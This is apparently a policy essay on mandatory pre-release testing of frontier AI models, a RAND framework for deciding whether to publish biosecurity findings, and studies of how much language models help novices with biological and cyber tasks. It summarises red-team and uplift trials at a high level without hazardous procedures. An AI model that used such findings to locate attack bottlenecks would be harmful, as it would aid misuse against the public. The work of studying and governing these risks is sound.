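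Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that voluntary tests can't replace government review and that private testers lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. He and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed that developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release and after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days to complete a review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment.

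Others want compulsory rules that divide the work differently. Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to test their models and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe. The Democratic congressman Ted Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

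Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and some Democrats and Republicans support mandatory rules for frontier models. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The leading US developers already take part in voluntary testing, and the government can change its tests without new legislation. But a developer can withdraw or hand over a model too late for a proper examination. Mandatory testing would fix this only if the evaluator had enough staff. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline, so an understaffed agency might delay a release and still learn little about the model.

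Neither the executive order nor Gottheimer's bill leaves time for a months-long trial like RAND's. In 30 days, evaluators could run agents through a prepared set of attacks and perhaps watch a few dozen novices, recruited in advance, try to use the agents. Larger human trials would have to continue after release, when evaluators could still use the results to adjust safeguards for existing products and choose tests for the next model.

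## Biosecurity findings and the limits of disclosure

Testers who find out which step of an attack AI makes easier have information that attackers would also want. In a 2025 working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Atanda and colleagues present a framework for this kind of problem in biology. The framework covers the publication of findings and does not measure what AI systems can do. They wrote it first for RAND's Meselson Center and suggest that other institutions adapt it.

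An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Almost any fact could help somebody do harm, so Atanda and colleagues focus on findings that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. One of their examples is al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, whose organisers copied methods from leading scientific journals and set up a basic laboratory, though the planned attack never happened. The case is good evidence that terrorists read scientific papers, but weaker evidence of how much the papers would have helped them.

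### Review before, during and after a project

When researchers propose a project, they fill in an initial 10-question form, which typically takes under half an hour. They state whether the work is likely to create an information hazard and, if so, who could exploit it, how bad the harm might be and how they would reduce the risk. They also describe the project's benefits, including any that would be lost if they kept the findings secret. Those who expect no hazard can skip most of the hazard questions.

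The second form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Researchers complete it within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint, when they should have a better idea of what they will find. They repeat both forms at the end, before publication, to catch unexpected hazards. The organisation's leaders review the answers and can pause or stop the project at any stage.

Starting early makes sense because a team can change a project's design more easily than it can withhold a finished study. The short forms also respond to a known problem with federal oversight. According to Atanda and colleagues, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, acknowledged that earlier policies had covered only a small fraction of the relevant research.

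### From scores to a publishing decision

In the second form, researchers score the likelihood of harm from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"). The authors adapted this scale from a US intelligence standard with seven probability ranges, merging the two lowest and the two highest. Researchers also score impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The team averages its answers on each scale, converts the averages into final scores and looks up the result on a five-by-five grid, where each cell belongs to one of four risk groups.

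| Risk group | Risk from disclosure | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Some | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Major | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Major | Do not conduct the research |

Suppose a team gives four likelihood answers of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and four impact answers of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The averages are

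(2 + 3 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 3 for likelihood

(1 + 2 + 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 2 for impact

If the final scores are also 3 and 2, the project falls into the intermediate group, and the team can publish its findings but should leave out its method. The leaders could still decide otherwise, because the grid has no axis for benefits, so they have to weigh those separately. For example, if hospitals needed the omitted method to prepare for an outbreak, the leaders might share it with them privately.

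Such grids were already familiar in the field, and SIPRI's *Biosecurity risk assessment in the life sciences* (2023) includes one. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge the grids' well-known weakness in rating unlikely disasters. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If a release would injure 100,000 people, a probability of 0.01 per cent gives an expected 10 injuries and a probability of 1 per cent gives 1,000. The grid gives both probabilities the same likelihood score of 1. Atanda and colleagues recommend calculating expected harm directly in such cases. That is good advice, but the grid is least reliable for unlikely catastrophes, which include many of the events that worry biosecurity researchers most.

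The impact scores are also less reliable than they look. They draw on questions about whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace it to the culprit. Atanda and colleagues recognise that researchers may lack the expertise to answer, so they accept "I don't know" and leave the leaders to look more closely. They tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, but they give no figures on whether different reviewers reach the same scores.

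### Who makes the decision

The leaders can consult an independent review entity, also called a Biosecurity Review Board in the framework, about findings that are especially novel, severe or hard to judge. Its members include outside experts and the organisation's own staff. They can recommend full publication, a redacted version, restricted sharing or, rarely, no research at all. But the leaders decide when to consult the board and whether to follow its advice.

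Atanda and colleagues admit that their approach relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fail to protect biosecurity adequately. A researcher who wrongly answers the first question by saying they expect no hazard will face much less scrutiny. Leaders may also want the funding or publicity that a project brings. Atanda and colleagues recommend that institutions appoint someone to monitor compliance, keep a log of decisions and consider publishing anonymised case summaries. These steps would help outsiders notice a pattern of lax decisions, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to overrule a decision.

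The RAND paper describes, but doesn't adopt, a stronger alternative from Snyder and colleagues (2025). They propose an independent authority that would offer technical help, let researchers report incidents without punishment and apply penalties that rise with the seriousness of a violation. This would largely remove the conflict of interest, but the authority would need expert staff who answer quickly. The federal advisory board is a discouraging precedent. According to Snyder and colleagues, officials have rarely consulted it on difficult experiments, and it stopped offering that kind of help after a controversy over bird flu research in 2012.

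### Reporting uplift and withholding details

Two of the papers that Sperisen co-authored seem to be in tension over disclosure. Aguirre and colleagues want developers to report uplift and a widely accessible database on misuse, while Atanda and colleagues give reasons for withholding some findings. This tension is an inference from reading the two papers together. Atanda and colleagues' framework covers biology but not cyberattacks, and they don't discuss uplift reports.

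The conflict is sharpest over bottlenecks, the hardest steps of an attack. If a developer reports that its model doubles novices' success at such a step, the report helps regulators decide where to demand safeguards but also shows attackers where the model is most useful. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a milder example, identifies several points in people's exchanges with AI where controls might limit malicious use while still allowing beneficial use. Developers need to know these points, but a detailed public list could also help someone trying to get around the controls.

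The framework's advice for intermediate risks, to publish results without the methodology, would solve only part of the problem. Readers can't judge an uplift estimate if they don't know how researchers obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for clarity about what effects a study was large enough to detect. It also warns that people in the comparison group may use AI at home or come across it in search results, and that incentives can greatly change performance. A developer can report on all of this, and so give readers much of what they need, without revealing the hazardous tasks.

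Researchers also have a good reason to be more open about cyberattacks than about biology. When they disclose a software flaw, its maker can often issue a patch within days or weeks, whereas vaccines usually take much longer to develop and distribute. Someone could therefore consistently support wide sharing in cybersecurity and more secrecy in biology.

Tiered disclosure would further reconcile the two sets of recommendations. A developer could publish the size of the effect and the study's basic design, give government evaluators the tasks and the bottlenecks, and let a few vetted researchers examine transcripts under supervision. The misuse database could work similarly, with public statistics on types of incident and restricted access to records of the prompts that worked.

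Others have proposed similar arrangements for biological research. infoDOCKET's *Making Science More Open is Good for Research—but Bad for Security* (2022) quotes a paper that recommends access-controlled repositories for the most dangerous research, including computer code and data. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led a RAND biosecurity study published in August 2026, wants tiered access to the biological data most open to misuse. Alongside these limits, she wants large new programmes to produce data for curing diseases.

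Restricted information can still leak. If 50 people receive a document and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even when officials share it only with those who need it. Smaller access tiers reduce the risk of leaks, but they also leave fewer people to find mistakes.

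A developer might also call a result hazardous because it was embarrassing. Someone outside the company should therefore decide which details to withhold, or at least be able to challenge the company's choice. Even independent experts would sometimes disagree. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of 11 experts' views on managing information hazards, one expert favours wider but responsible sharing, while another would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary.

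### How much AI helps with biology

The value of secrecy depends partly on whether people can turn information into a weapon. Sperisen did not write or co-write any of the biological uplift studies discussed here, including those from RAND.

RAND concluded in 2024 that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. In its red-team study, teams of participants playing attackers planned with either a language model and the internet or the internet alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that the study had 15 teams and found no significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect, and the models it tested are now long out of date.

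Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, reject this kind of reassurance. They dispute that would-be attackers will fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained through laboratory work. As a counterexample, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They argue that AI models can put the elements of such success into words, and they report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a virus. They assessed the quality of the instructions but did not test whether novices could follow them.

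In a later laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet. The tasks together modelled a complex virology procedure. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the internet-only group.

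An approximate 95 per cent range for the effect on completion runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. This is fairly strong evidence against a large gain, although the trial could have missed a rise from about 7 to 12 per cent. AI probably helped people get through more of the intermediate steps, which resembles the early-stage uplift in RAND's cyber trial. The result doesn't entirely refute Brent and McKelvey, because a determined attacker might persist for much longer than a volunteer. But it is a good reason to doubt that accurate instructions are enough for most beginners.

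Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate and outperformed experts on some tasks. These results are compatible with the laboratory trial's, since a person can find the right answer on a computer and still fail to carry out the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

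Policymakers may get very different impressions depending on which studies they read. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials as evidence that AI significantly improves what people with modest scientific backgrounds produce. That is a fair summary of some of the computer-based studies, but it would be misleading if applied to completing laboratory procedures.

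AI agents could change the findings on biosecurity, as they did in cybersecurity. In June 2026, on the same day as Sperisen's follow-up on cyber agents, RAND released a study of whether agents can use specialised biological software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models. Many scored around 80 per cent when asked to choose software for a stated function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic design problem. The agents could also operate two of the tools, though most did so inconsistently. Giving them more biological information didn't reliably help.

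Low scores partly reflect safeguards, because Lee and colleagues found that the leading closed models often declined risky questions or had their answers blocked by filters. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse on the design problems. Even so, the contrast with cybersecurity is considerable, because a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, while an agent that designs a protein still needs a person or an automated laboratory to make it.

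### US policy and biological thresholds

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, until a new policy was in place. He also told officials to replace the 2024 oversight policy. Atanda and colleagues take their definition of a serious information hazard from that 2024 policy, so institutions using the framework may need to revise it as federal rules change.

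Federal reviews of this kind have mainly covered government-funded research, so work funded by philanthropists, as the RAND framework was, can fall outside them. According to Atanda and colleagues, the Risky Research Review Act, a 2024 Senate bill, was meant to address research without federal funding. Some biosafety specialists argued that the bill would do more harm than good. Until a law covers such research, an institution's own review may be the only one it gets, which makes both the framework and its reliance on self-regulation more important.

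AI developers set their own limits on biological capabilities. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, while CB-2 concerns help in making new and potentially far more destructive ones. Trials with novices are relevant mainly to CB-1, because the people most likely to make a new weapon would already have laboratory skills.

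*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains why low uplift for experts could still be dangerous. Well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they can already do a lot, but a modest improvement could matter more when they also have specialist staff and advanced equipment. An average across all users would hide this risk. Developers can respond by restricting a capability directly. Axios reports that Anthropic has withheld protein design and other research biology from general users of its most capable model.

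The AI Action Plan focuses more on access to materials. It calls for institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also recommends that suppliers share information about suspicious customers with one another, which is a form of tiered disclosure. Belfer Center researchers likewise see security and innovation as compatible, though they accept that regulation has compliance costs. Unlike secrecy, screening can still stop an attacker who already has the information.
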